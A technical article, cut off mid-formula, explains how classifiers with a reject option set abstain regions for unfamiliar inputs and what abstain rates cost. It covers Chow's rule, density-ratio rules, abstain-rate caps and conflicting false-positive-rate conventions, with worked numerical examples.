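# Abstaining on Out-of-Distribution Inputs: How Deployed Classifiers Set Abstain Regions and What High Abstain Rates Cost

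## What it means for a classifier to abstain, and how abstentions are counted

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "healthy" or "diseased" for a scan, or "honest" or "fraudulent" for a payment. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even when no label on the list is right. A classifier with an abstain option (called a "reject option" in older literature) can return no label. The surrounding system then sends the input to a person or a slower model, or takes a default action such as holding the payment. The abstain region is the set of inputs on which the classifier abstains. A larger region usually means fewer wrong labels and more work for whoever handles the abstentions.

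The idea of abstaining began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated recognizing worn and noisy print as a problem in statistical decision theory and looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimal rejection rule and a general relation between errors and rejections. Inputs of an unknown kind need a different method. Smyth and Mellstrom (1992), in *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis*, used density estimates to reject unknown classes in a NASA fault-diagnosis task. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed using density estimates to check neural network inputs and tried this on monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

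### One input's path through a system

For *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for medical images, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on one type of MRI brain scan to separate cognitively normal people from people with Alzheimer's disease. If a hospital ran such a classifier on a scan showing a large brain tumour, neither label would fit.

The classifier computes a number called a logit for each label, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive values that add up to one. The largest of these values is the classifier's confidence. For the tumour scan, the output might be "Alzheimer's disease, 0.97" (an invented figure).

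A density model estimates how probable the scan is under the training data. It can work on the pixels or on the classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers that one of its layers outputs. A simple density model fits a few bell-shaped distributions to the representations of the training scans, and a new representation z that lies far from all of them gets a low density p(z). The negative logarithm, −log p(z), is a convenient out-of-distribution (OOD) score because it rises as the density falls.

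The last step compares the input's score with a threshold, λ, which is the rule's only free number. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used image benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat an input as out of distribution if its score is at least λ, and as familiar otherwise. If the scan's score is below λ, the system enters the label "Alzheimer's disease" in the patient's record. Otherwise, it withholds the label and a radiologist reads the scan.

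Real systems arrange these parts in different ways. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish three designs by how data flows between the classifier and the component that rejects:

- A separated rejector, such as the density model above, ignores the classifier's output. Engineers can add it to an existing classifier, and if it runs first it saves the cost of classifying inputs that it turns away. It has no information about where the classifier tends to err.
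- A dependent rejector uses the classifier's output, typically by putting a threshold on confidence.
- An integrated rejector is part of the classifier itself, as one more possible output.

*GLiDE* (2026), which presents a fast decision model distilled from larger reasoning models, makes a practical distinction between a threshold and a learned "I don't know" answer. Operators can change a threshold at any time after training, but a learned answer depends on the training examples, so changing it requires retraining. A system can use both.

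*READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, argues that an abstention rate alone is not enough to judge whether a deployment is acceptable, because it doesn't measure how the deferred cases turn out. If a classifier defers a scan to a radiologist who has a two-week backlog or misreads the scan, the system has moved the error to the review stage.

### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

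An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the distribution on which developers trained and calibrated the classifier, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work and propose a strict one, under which a distribution is OOD if some region can always be found that holds as close to all of its probability as one likes and as little of the ID probability as one likes. Their example is a picture of a car sent to an animal classifier.

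Real shifts are often less clear-cut than that. Gutbrod and colleagues held back all the scans from one model of MRI scanner and used them to test a change of source. The kind of patient and the two labels stay the same, and only the machine differs. Zhang and colleagues count such inputs as in-distribution, because a blurry dog is still a dog and a good classifier should label it. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors tested on whether they can separate these scans from the familiar ones, because medical training data is scarce and a classifier may not generalize to a new machine. I think most operators would agree that this wider usage, which counts a new kind of source as OOD, suits deployment better, since nobody has calibrated the classifier on the new scanner.

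Because of this choice, in all the counts below, the number of OOD inputs that a system accepts is an upper limit on the errors they cause. An accepted tumour scan always gets a wrong label, because no right one exists, but an accepted scan from a new machine may well get the right label.

### Ambiguity and novelty

A system may also abstain on a familiar input. For example, a scan of the usual type may show mild brain shrinkage that is about as common among healthy old people as among early Alzheimer's patients. Withholding a label here is ambiguity abstention, because two known classes are about equally likely. Withholding a label from the tumour scan is novelty abstention, because the input is unlike the training data, however confident the classifier is. As Hendrickx and colleagues explain, more training data of the same kind does little for the ambiguous case if the classes truly overlap.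 Adding examples of tumours to the training data, however, could make the tumour scan a familiar input.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of labels instead of a single label, distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. For each candidate label, it computes a p-value, the fraction of past examples at least as strange as the new input would be if it had that label. It keeps every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen threshold, ε. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to problems with two classes. If ε is 0.05, p-values of 0.40 and 0.01 leave one label, which the system outputs. P-values of 0.30 and 0.22 leave both labels, which indicates ambiguity, while p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 leave neither, which indicates novelty.

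Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also list the usual causes of ambiguity and novelty. Overlapping classes and mislabelled training examples lead to ambiguity. Novelty can come from a shift between training and deployment, or from an input that is rare. For example, a scan of an unusual but legitimate brain, from the same scanner and the same population, can land in the region meant for tumours and CT scans. A novelty detector will therefore flag some ID inputs even without any shift.

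Ambiguity abstention depends on P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, while novelty abstention depends on P(x), the probability of encountering that input at all. A model that has learned only P(y|x) has no estimate of P(x), so Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that it cannot support novelty abstention. A pure density model, which estimates only P(x), can identify a scan as typical but cannot indicate which label it should have.

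### Why confidence can peak far from the training data

Low confidence is not enough for both purposes, because softmax values always add up to one over the known labels, with none of that total set aside for "something else".

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its mean confidence was 91%. It was 92% on images of typeface characters and 86% on digits that the network misclassified. Values this high give no warning on their own, but a random digit image received higher confidence than a random noise image about 90% of the time, so a well-placed threshold on confidence would have caught much of the noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this method as a baseline for later work to improve on.

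There is a mathematical reason to expect worse. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network cuts the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

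f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

Now take an input x and scale it up to αx, moving away from the origin in a straight line. Because the regions are finite in number, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the top label i and any other label j is

α (v_i − v_j) · x + (a_i − a_j)

and this grows in proportion to α. Softmax takes exponentials of the logits, so the confidence tends to 1. With two labels, no constants and a logit gap of 1 at the starting point, confidence is 73%. Five times as far out it is 99.3%, and ten times as far out 99.995%. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the network ever saw data out there.

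The theorem holds for almost every direction unless two labels have identical weights in a region, which rarely happens in a trained network. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant, does not help because the gap still grows without limit. Abstaining on low confidence does not help either.

The result requires inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to images, for which the noise experiment is better evidence. It also does not hold for every network design. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from stored points, give nearly equal confidence to every label far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a class of a suitable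 form stops confidence in the original labels from growing arbitrarily high. A density model can also supply the missing P(x), though density models also fail on some unfamiliar images.

### The rates

Every input is either in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD), and the system either accepts it and gives it a label or abstains. Most of the important quantities are ratios of the counts of these four combinations.

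| Rate | Definition |
|---|---|
| Abstain rate | abstentions ÷ all inputs |
| Coverage | labels given ÷ all inputs, or 1 − abstain rate |
| ID abstain rate | ID inputs on which the system abstains ÷ all ID inputs |
| OOD miss rate | OOD inputs accepted ÷ all OOD inputs |
| Selective risk | wrong labels given ÷ all labels given |
| Classifier false-positive rate | truly negative inputs labelled positive ÷ all truly negative inputs |
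| FPR95 | usually the OOD miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs |

If the system uses both kinds of abstention, the ID abstain rate counts both. It is not quite a rate of mistakes, because abstaining on a familiar input is a good outcome when the classifier would have mislabelled it.

Selective risk and coverage should be considered together, because a system that labels only its easiest input each day can have a selective risk of zero. Hendrickx and colleagues call a system inadequate for practical use if it labels almost every input but does so badly, or if it labels well but abstains on almost every input.

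A classifier's false-positive rate can also fall just because it abstains more, and this is easier to overlook. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, compared abstention rules on 15 datasets, including credit default, card fraud and truck failures. Their false-positive rate divides by all truly negative cases, including those sent to human review. Suppose a classifier falsely labels 300 of 10,000 honest payments as fraud, a rate of 3%. If an abstain region then covers 1,000 of those payments, including 150 of the falsely labeled ones, the rate falls to 1.5% even though the classifier itself is unchanged. People now have 1,000 more payments to check, which the false-positive rate doesn't reflect, so Singh and colleagues include the total abstention rate as a separate term in their cost formula.

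Question-answering benchmarks have rates similar to the OOD miss rate and the ID abstain rate. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning over patient records, includes cases whose correct verdict is "indeterminate". Its over-commitment rate is the share of those cases that get a definite answer, and its over-abstention rate is the share of answerable cases that get none. These rates divide cases by whether the record supports an answer, rather than by whether they come from the training distribution.

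### Three meanings of "false-positive rate"

A false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the total number of false positives and true negatives. It depends on which class a writer calls positive, and writers on abstention follow three conventions.

"False positive" has three meanings in these papers. Some papers treat in-distribution (ID) inputs as positive, so a false positive is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input accepted as ID. *In or Out?* (2023), which uses ImageNet benchmarks, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both use the term this way. Other papers, including *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023), treat OOD inputs as positive, so a false positive is an ID input flagged as OOD. Singh and colleagues use the term as in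 ordinary classification, where a false positive is a legitimate payment labelled as fraud.

The choice of positive class can change within a single project. The original *OpenOOD* (2022) treats ID inputs as positive, but its successor by Zhang and colleagues uses OOD inputs instead. Gutbrod and colleagues state that OOD is their positive class, then describe their FPR95 as the false-positive rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Read literally, that rate would be 5% for every detector, because the false positives would be the remaining 5% of ID inputs, so the figure makes sense only as the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses.

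Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but swap the two definitions without explanation, so they gave each version its own subscript. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that FPR95 is a different metric under each definition. They tested ODIN, a detector based on adjusted softmax confidence, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. At the threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar photographs, ODIN accepted 50.9% of the images in SVHN, a set of house numbers. Its false-positive rate at that threshold is 5% if false positives are flagged familiar photographs, or 51% if they are accepted house numbers. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 19.6%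 of the familiar photographs and accepted 17.0% of the house numbers.

From here on, "OOD miss rate" means the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts, "ID abstain rate" means the share of familiar inputs on which it abstains, and "classifier false-positive rate" means the share of negatives that the classifier labels positive.

At the 5% threshold in the same experiment, ODIN accepted only 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of object photographs. An OOD miss rate is specific to the source of the OOD inputs, but a deployed system needs one threshold for all sources.

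### From rates to a day's work

None of the rates measured on ID or OOD inputs alone gives the number of abstentions a system will produce. For that one also needs g, the OOD share of traffic. Narasimhan and colleagues model incoming data as a mixture of an ID and an OOD distribution, and the abstain rate follows from it directly. A fraction 1 − g of inputs is ID, and the system abstains on those at the ID abstain rate. The remaining fraction g is OOD, and the system abstains on whichever of those it does not miss. Adding the two parts:

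abstain rate = (1 − g) × ID abstain rate + g × (1 − OOD miss rate)

A system might receive 100,000 inputs a day, 2% of them OOD, with an ID abstain rate of 5% and an OOD miss rate of 60%.

| | Accepted | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 93,100 | 4,900 | 98,000 |
| OOD inputs | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| All inputs | 94,300 | 5,700 | 100,000 |

The system abstains on 5,700 inputs, an abstain rate of 5.7%. Of these, 4,900 (86%) are familiar inputs and 800 are OOD, so reviewers handle about seven cases for each OOD input they find. Another 1,200 OOD inputs still get a label. Abstaining prevents at most 800 wrong labels on OOD inputs, plus any wrong labels the classifier would have given the 4,900 familiar inputs. If its error rate on those familiar inputs were 3%, abstaining would prevent another 147 wrong labels.

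Even if the OOD miss rate fell to zero, with the ID abstain rate still at 5%, 71% of the system's 6,900 abstentions would be on familiar inputs, because there are 49 ID inputs for every OOD one. Benchmarks can hide this imbalance. The "detection error" in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, for instance, assumes equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. With g at 50% and the original ID abstain and OOD miss rates, only 11% of abstentions would be on familiar inputs.

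The FPR95 convention accepts 95% of ID inputs, so it also fixes the ID abstain rate at 5%. With 98,000 ID inputs a day, that means 4,900 daily abstentions, not counting any on OOD inputs. Whether that number is tolerable depends on staffing, which benchmark scores don't measure.

Operators face a further difficulty, which is that they can see the abstain rate but usually not g or the OOD miss rate. Rearranging the formula gives

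g = (abstain rate − ID abstain rate) ÷ (1 − OOD miss rate − ID abstain rate)

Suppose the operator observes an abstain rate of 5.7% and assumes the 5% rate from calibration still holds. If the detector misses nothing, OOD inputs make up 0.7% of traffic. If it misses 60% of them, they make up 2%. If it misses 90%, they make up 14%, and the system labels 12,600 of them a day even though its abstain rate is only 0.7 percentage points above the calibration rate. Someone has to check a sample of accepted inputs to tell these cases apart.

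## Decision theory: where the abstain region should lie

An operator can measure an ID abstain rate or an OOD miss rate only after someone has chosen an abstain region. Given the loss for each outcome and the true probabilities, decision theory specifies which inputs the system should abstain on. No deployed system has the true probabilities, but the solution shows which quantities it has to estimate. A density model alone supplies only some of them.

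### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and every abstention costs c. If the system gives input x the label y, it is wrong with probability 1 − P(y|x). The cheapest label is therefore the most probable one, and its expected cost is 1 − max P(y|x). Since one decision has no effect on the cost of another, the system minimizes its total cost by taking the cheaper option for each input separately. It should abstain when

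1 − max P(y|x) > c

or, equivalently, when the highest class probability is below 1 − c. This is Chow's rule. If c is 0.1, ten abstentions cost as much as one error, and the system abstains whenever its best label has less than a 90% chance of being right. With two classes the best label is always at least 50% likely, so the system never abstains if c is 0.5 or more.

When some errors are worse than others, a classifier should find the label with the lowest expected loss and abstain if that loss exceeds c. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) give this rule for any table of error losses in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*.

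When all errors are equally bad, only the top probability matters. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out that entropy, a common measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is then the wrong score. Take one input with class probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and another with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The second has higher entropy, but the first is more likely to get a wrong label, so a system that can abstain on only one of them should abstain on the first.

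The rule also requires probabilities that match the classifier's actual accuracy. If a classifier reports 95% confidence on inputs it gets right 85% of the time, a system with c = 0.1 will label all of them, with an expected loss of 0.15 each.

A one-dimensional example makes the region visible. Let the input be a single measurement x, with two equally common classes. Values in the left class follow N(−2, 1), a bell curve centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and values in the right class follow N(2, 1). Bayes' theorem gives

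P(right | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4x))

which reaches 90% at x = ln(9)/4, or 0.55. At c = 0.1 the system abstains when |x| is below 0.55, which covers 6.8% of ID inputs. If it labelled everything, 2.3% of its labels would be wrong. Abstaining prevents about three quarters of those errors, and roughly one in four of the inputs it hands over would have received a wrong label.

Now suppose an input arrives at x = 9. By the formula, the probability that it belongs to the left class is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so under Chow's rule the system labels it "right" instead of abstaining, even though almost no member of either class lands there. P(y|x) is the probability of a label assuming the input came from one of the known classes, and the rule doesn't test that assumption. Hein and colleagues showed that trained networks can be overconfident far from their data, but this failure is more basic because it happens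 even though the probabilities are exact.

Chow's rule can still abstain on a novel input that happens to fall between the known classes, but Narasimhan and colleagues show that this is unreliable. A threshold on the highest class probability can give arbitrarily bad decisions even in open-set classification, where the unknown inputs are closely related to the known classes. A threshold on the largest logit can fail too, because the logit also contains no information about where OOD inputs occur.

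### Adding a cost for unfamiliar inputs

Let p_in(x) be the density of ID inputs at x, and p_out(x) the density of OOD inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues attach a weight to each of three events:

- c_in is the cost of abstaining on an ID input.
- c_out is the cost of labelling an OOD input.
- 1 − c_in − c_out is the cost of giving an ID input the wrong label.

The weights add up to one because only their ratios affect the decision. At a point x, labelling contributes this much to the total cost:

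(1 − c_in − c_out) · p_in(x) · (1 − max P(y|x)) + c_out · p_out(x)

Abstaining contributes c_in · p_in(x). The system should abstain when labelling contributes more, and dividing both sides by p_in(x) gives the combined rule:

(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − max P(y|x)) + c_out · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

Where p_in(x) is zero, abstaining costs nothing and the system always abstains.

Setting c_out to zero recovers Chow's rule, with c equal to c_in/(1 − c_in). If c_in and c_out add up to one, wrong labels on familiar inputs carry no penalty, and the rule depends only on the density ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x). Between these extremes, the rule adds a term for ambiguity to a term for unusualness, so an input that is somewhat ambiguous and somewhat unusual can cross the threshold even if neither property would be enough by itself. An earlier method, SIRC, multiplies two such scores instead. It works well in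 practice, but Narasimhan and colleagues show that its form is not optimal in general.

Few operators could say what c_in and c_out should be. Narasimhan and colleagues have the operator state a budget for the total abstain rate and a weight for accepted OOD inputs. They then tune a single multiplier until the system meets the budget, and compute c_in and c_out from that multiplier and the share of OOD inputs in the traffic. Both values therefore reflect how often OOD inputs occur as well as how heavily each error is weighted.

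Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, keep prices and frequencies apart. With g as the OOD share of traffic and a cost of 1 for a wrong label on an ID input, their system abstains when

1 − max P(y|x) + (a − b) · g/(1 − g) · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c

Here a is the loss from labelling an OOD input, b is the loss from abstaining on one, and c is the loss from abstaining on an ID input. The values of a and b matter only through their difference, a − b, because an OOD input incurs a loss either way. This version can also account for the extra time a radiologist may need to read a strange scan, compared with an ambiguous one of the usual type.

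If a is 1, b and c are 0.1 and g is 2%, the multiplier in front of the density ratio is 0.018. Rescaling to the weights of Narasimhan and colleagues gives a c_in of 0.089 and a c_out of 0.016. c_out is small because OOD inputs are rare, even though the loss from labelling one is ten times the loss from reviewing it.

### What a plain density threshold assumes

The combined rule needs a ratio of two densities, but a density model trained on ID data estimates only p_in(x). An engineer who flags every input with p_in(x) below some constant is using the ratio test with p_out(x) held constant, which assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space.

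Suppose first that this is true in the one-dimensional example, with OOD inputs uniform on the interval from −10 to 10. Then p_out is 0.05 throughout the interval. With both costs at 0.5, the combined rule flags inputs where p_in is below p_out, which are those with |x| above 3.66. It flags 4.8% of ID inputs and 63% of OOD inputs.

Suppose the OOD inputs instead come from a single unknown class centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The same density threshold still flags 4.8% of ID inputs but almost none of the unknown class, which lies between the two known ones. Chow's region would flag 73% of it. The ID data are the same in both cases, so the engineer could not have foreseen this failure by estimating p_in more accurately.

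The meaning of "evenly" also depends on the measurement scale. If the engineer replaces a measurement by its logarithm, the densities rise at some inputs and fall at others, so a fixed density threshold flags a different set of inputs. The ratio p_out/p_in stays the same because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor at each input. Estimating densities for images raises further problems, which benchmark experiments have examined in detail.

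### Two regions in one example

With uniform OOD inputs, the density test and Chow's rule at c = 0.1 never abstain on the same input. Chow's rule abstains in the strip between the classes, where inputs are fairly common but hard to label. The density test abstains in the two tails, where inputs of the known classes are rare but would be easy to label. At the inner edge of the tails, the chance of confusing the two classes is about one in two million, so abstaining on the 4.8% of ID inputs that fall in the tails prevents essentially no errors on them, and the test is useful only for the OOD inputs it catches.

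The separation is not guaranteed. At x = 0 the ID density is 0.054, barely above the OOD density of 0.05. If the OOD inputs were uniform on the slightly narrower interval from −9 to 9, the density test would also flag inputs with |x| below 0.14.

The costs of these choices can be worked out for a day with 100,000 inputs, of which 2,000 are OOD. An error on either kind of input costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.1. Calculated figures are rounded to the nearest ten.

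| Rule | Wrong labels on ID inputs | OOD inputs labelled | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything | 2,230 | 2,000 | 0 | 4,230 |
| Chow's rule | 530 | 1,890 | 6,780 | 3,100 |
| Density test (p_in below p_out) | 2,230 | 730 | 5,980 | 3,560 |
| Abstain if either rule says so | 530 | 620 | 12,760 | 2,430 |
| Combined rule | 480 | 780 | 9,050 | 2,160 |

The combined rule abstains when |x| is below 0.58 or above 4.48. It abstains 3,710 fewer times a day than the other two rules run side by side, mainly because its outer boundary is 4.48 instead of 3.66. OOD inputs are too rare to justify abstaining on every ID input beyond 3.66.

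That outer boundary depends heavily on g, the OOD share. If g were 20% instead of 2%, with the same costs, the system should abstain below 1.07 and above 3.07, and would hand over about 32% of its ID inputs. Operators can't easily observe g, and one whose guess is off by a factor of ten will use the wrong region.

Something similar happens in real data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compares an OOD detector with a threshold on softmax confidence, using recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The detector alone accepted 98.5% of familiar recordings, and 80.8% of the labels were correct. When the test data also contained OOD recordings, it accepted 49.5% of the data, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 80.7%. The confidence threshold improved accuracy on familiar recordings but did not protect effectively against OOD ones. Combining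 the two methods gave the highest accuracy both with and without OOD recordings.

### A price, a cap or a limit on each error

The penalty for each abstention is the hardest of these numbers to supply. Franc, Prusa and Voracek note that errors and abstentions are often measured in different physical units. A hospital, for example, would have to convert missed diagnoses into hours of a radiologist's time.

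*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) replaces the penalty for each abstention with a limit on the share of inputs the system may abstain on, and minimizes errors on the rest. This setup is intended for cases where nobody can set the penalty but the speed of processing abstained inputs is the bottleneck. The best strategy is to rank inputs by their probability of error and abstain on the highest-ranked ones until the limit is reached. If many inputs tie at the boundary, the system abstains on some of them at random. The resulting region has the same form as Chow's, but the threshold has to come from data. Unlabelled inputs are enough for this step, because counting abstentions does not require labels.

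An operator could also cap the selective risk and minimize abstentions within that cap. Franc and colleagues prove that setting a penalty for abstaining, a minimum coverage or a maximum selective risk leads in each case to a threshold on the expected loss of the best label. The three formulations differ only in how they set the threshold.

Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, put a separate limit on each class's error rate. For each of two classes, they learn a region that contains all but a permitted fraction of that class's members. An input that falls in only one region gets that class's label, and the system abstains where the regions overlap. They aim to make the overlap as small as possible. If class 0 is the negative class, its limit directly caps the classifier's false-positive rate.

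In the one-dimensional example, with ID inputs only, the four formulations give these regions:

| What the operator fixes | Abstain region | ID abstain rate | Error probability at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.1 per abstention | −0.55 to 0.55 | 6.8% | 10% |
| Abstain rate of at most 5% | −0.43 to 0.43 | 5.0% | 15% |
| Selective risk of at most 1% | −0.34 to 0.34 | 3.9% | 20% |
| Error rate of at most 1% in each class | −0.33 to 0.33 | 3.7% | 21% |

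The regions look alike because the example is symmetric and nothing in it changes. If the classes move closer together, to −1.5 and 1.5, and the operator recomputes each region, a penalty of 0.1 per abstention makes the system abstain on 21% of inputs. Limits of 1% error per class raise the abstain rate to 24%. With the 5% cap, the system still abstains on at most 5% of inputs, but it accepts some with up to a 36% chance of error. A penalty or an error limit restrains errors by sending reviewers more inputs, while a cap limits their workload and lets errors increase.

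A cap on the abstain rate protects the reviewers only if somebody keeps the threshold up to date. Shekhar and colleagues assume that the unlabelled sample comes from the same distribution as future traffic, and a burst of new inputs breaks that assumption. If the operator kept the old cut-off of a 15% error probability, the abstain rate would rise from 5% to 16%.

Their formal guarantee also includes a margin for sampling error, which is √(72 ln(4m)/m) for m unlabelled inputs. With 100,000 inputs, the margin is 9.6 percentage points, which is too large to certify a 5% cap. Reducing it to one point takes about 13 million inputs. The bound is very conservative. For a fixed region with a 5% abstain rate, the standard error from 100,000 independent inputs is only about 0.07 points. In practice, I expect changes in the traffic to cause more problems than sampling error.

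Separate limits suit tasks where the two errors have very different consequences. If the right-hand class in the example is a disease, and the hospital lowers its permitted miss rate from 1% to 0.1% but keeps the limit for healthy people at 1%, the abstain rate rises from 3.7% to 10.9%. Most of the extra abstentions are on healthy people.

With finite data, the basic method of Kalan and colleagues can exceed each class's error limit by up to a margin that shrinks with the number of training examples from that class. For a rare class such as fraud, the margin can stay wide even in a very large dataset. If the regions are chosen without randomness, requiring no margin can force the classifier to abstain on everything. Kalan and colleagues construct a case in which every available pair of regions strictly below the limits does this, although a pair that meets the limits exactly would never abstain.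 A randomized version of the method removes the margin. It sometimes replaces a class's region with the whole input space, so that no member of that class can get the wrong label, and the probability of doing so grows with the basic method's margin. With high probability, the error rates averaged over these random choices then stay within the limits, but the classifier abstains more often.

Their method has no rule for abstaining on novel inputs. An input can fall outside both regions, and by convention the system then assigns it to class 0. If class 0 is "healthy", a scan unlike anything in the training data could get that label. An operator could send such inputs to review instead, but the total number of abstentions would then exceed the number the method minimizes.

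### What unlabelled traffic can add

The combined rule needs p_out, which ID data cannot supply. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove more generally in *SCOD* that, without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm that sees only ID examples can be sure of getting close to the best combination of classifier and abstain region, however many examples it has. In the one-dimensional example, OOD inputs could be spread from −10 to 10 or come from an unknown class clustered at 0. The ID data would be the same in both cases, but the best abstain regions would differ.

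The *SCOD* paper gives a formulation that does not require g, which it describes as unknown and often changing in practice. The operator sets the smallest acceptable share of ID inputs to label, and the system minimizes a weighted sum of its selective risk on ID inputs and its OOD miss rate. A threshold on a weighted sum of the error probability and the density ratio still defines the best abstain region, so the system still needs p_out. Limiting the ID abstain rate also does not control the total number of abstentions, which depends on how many OOD inputs arrive.

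A running system does collect unlabelled traffic, which mixes ID and OOD inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues use it to estimate the density ratio. They train a model to distinguish known ID inputs from the mixture, which gives an estimate of p_mix(x)/p_in(x). Since the mixture contains ID inputs in proportion 1 − g and OOD inputs in proportion g,

p_out(x)/p_in(x) = (p_mix(x)/p_in(x) − (1 − g)) / g

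They find g from inputs that are certain to be ID. For these inputs, p_out is zero, so the ratio p_mix/p_in equals 1 − g. If that ratio is 0.98, g is 2%. A new input with a ratio of 3 is then 101 times as probable under the OOD distribution as under the ID one. With the costs in the table above, that is easily enough to justify abstaining.

This works only while future OOD inputs resemble those in the collected traffic, because the estimate doesn't account for new kinds of input. The method also needs some inputs that no OOD source could produce. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest choosing prototypical examples, such as clear pictures of cats and dogs, but in their experiments they use a random sample of ID data. If OOD inputs sometimes look like the chosen inputs, the estimate of g is too low.

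### Kalai and Kanade's guarantee

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, use unlabelled inputs without estimating any density. A developer has n labelled training examples from one distribution and a batch of n unlabelled test inputs from another, which may differ from the first in any way. The method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier that fits the training examples perfectly.
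2. Consider every other classifier of the same family that also fits them perfectly. Any of these could be the true one.
3. Choose the abstentions that minimize the cost on the test batch in the worst case, meaning under whichever of these candidates makes the remaining labels most expensive.

To find the worst candidate, the developer flips the predicted labels on the test inputs and retrains, giving the training examples enough weight that the new classifier still fits them all. Labelling is safe where no candidate can disagree with the original classifier.

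It would be simpler to abstain on every test input about which any two candidates disagree, but Kalai and Kanade point out that this can mean abstaining on the whole batch even when the distribution has not shifted. In a flexible family, each input may have some candidate that disagrees about it. Their worst case considers one candidate at a time, and a single candidate that fits all the training data usually cannot disagree about the whole batch.

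For two classes, the expected cost per test input is at most

c · D + 2d · log₂(3n)/n

D is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The number d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The second term is a standard error bound for the case without shift, so the shift adds at most c · D to the loss. A developer who knew exactly which inputs were new and abstained on those would incur roughly the same added loss.

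Suppose 10% of test inputs come from a region that contains no training data, while the rest follow the training distribution. With c = 0.1, d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.010 + 0.004, or about 0.014. Since each abstention counts as 0.1 of an error, the expected abstain rate is at most 14%, and the expected share of mislabeled inputs is at most 1.4%.

The distance D can overstate the problem. If training inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and test inputs are uniform on its lower half, D is 0.5, even though the training distribution covers every test input. Kalai and Kanade give a tighter bound for such cases, in which the shift term is zero and the other term doubles.

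The guarantee rests on assumptions that deployed image classifiers do not meet. With 100,000 examples, the second term exceeds 1 once the VC dimension d passes about 2,750. A modern neural network's VC dimension is far higher, so the bound is not useful for such a network. The theorem for classification also requires error-free training labels and a single function from a known family that correctly labels every training and test input. No such function exists when classes overlap, as they do in the one-dimensional example.

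The guarantee can cover a scan from a new machine, but not a scan of a tumour from an unknown class, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for it.

The basic method also works on a batch, but most systems receive inputs one at a time. Kalai and Kanade handle each new input by swapping it into the old batch and solving the optimization problem again. The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the batch.

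### Density ratios without OOD samples

Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, build an abstain region from an existing classifier without using OOD samples. They look for an "idealized" distribution of inputs on which the classifier would do well, with a penalty for differing too much from the real data distribution. They then divide the idealized density by the real one, which gives a different ratio from p_out/p_in, and abstain where the result is low, because excluding those inputs would improve the classifier's performance.

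For the most common penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ratio has a simple formula:

ratio(x) = e^(−L(x)/w) / Z

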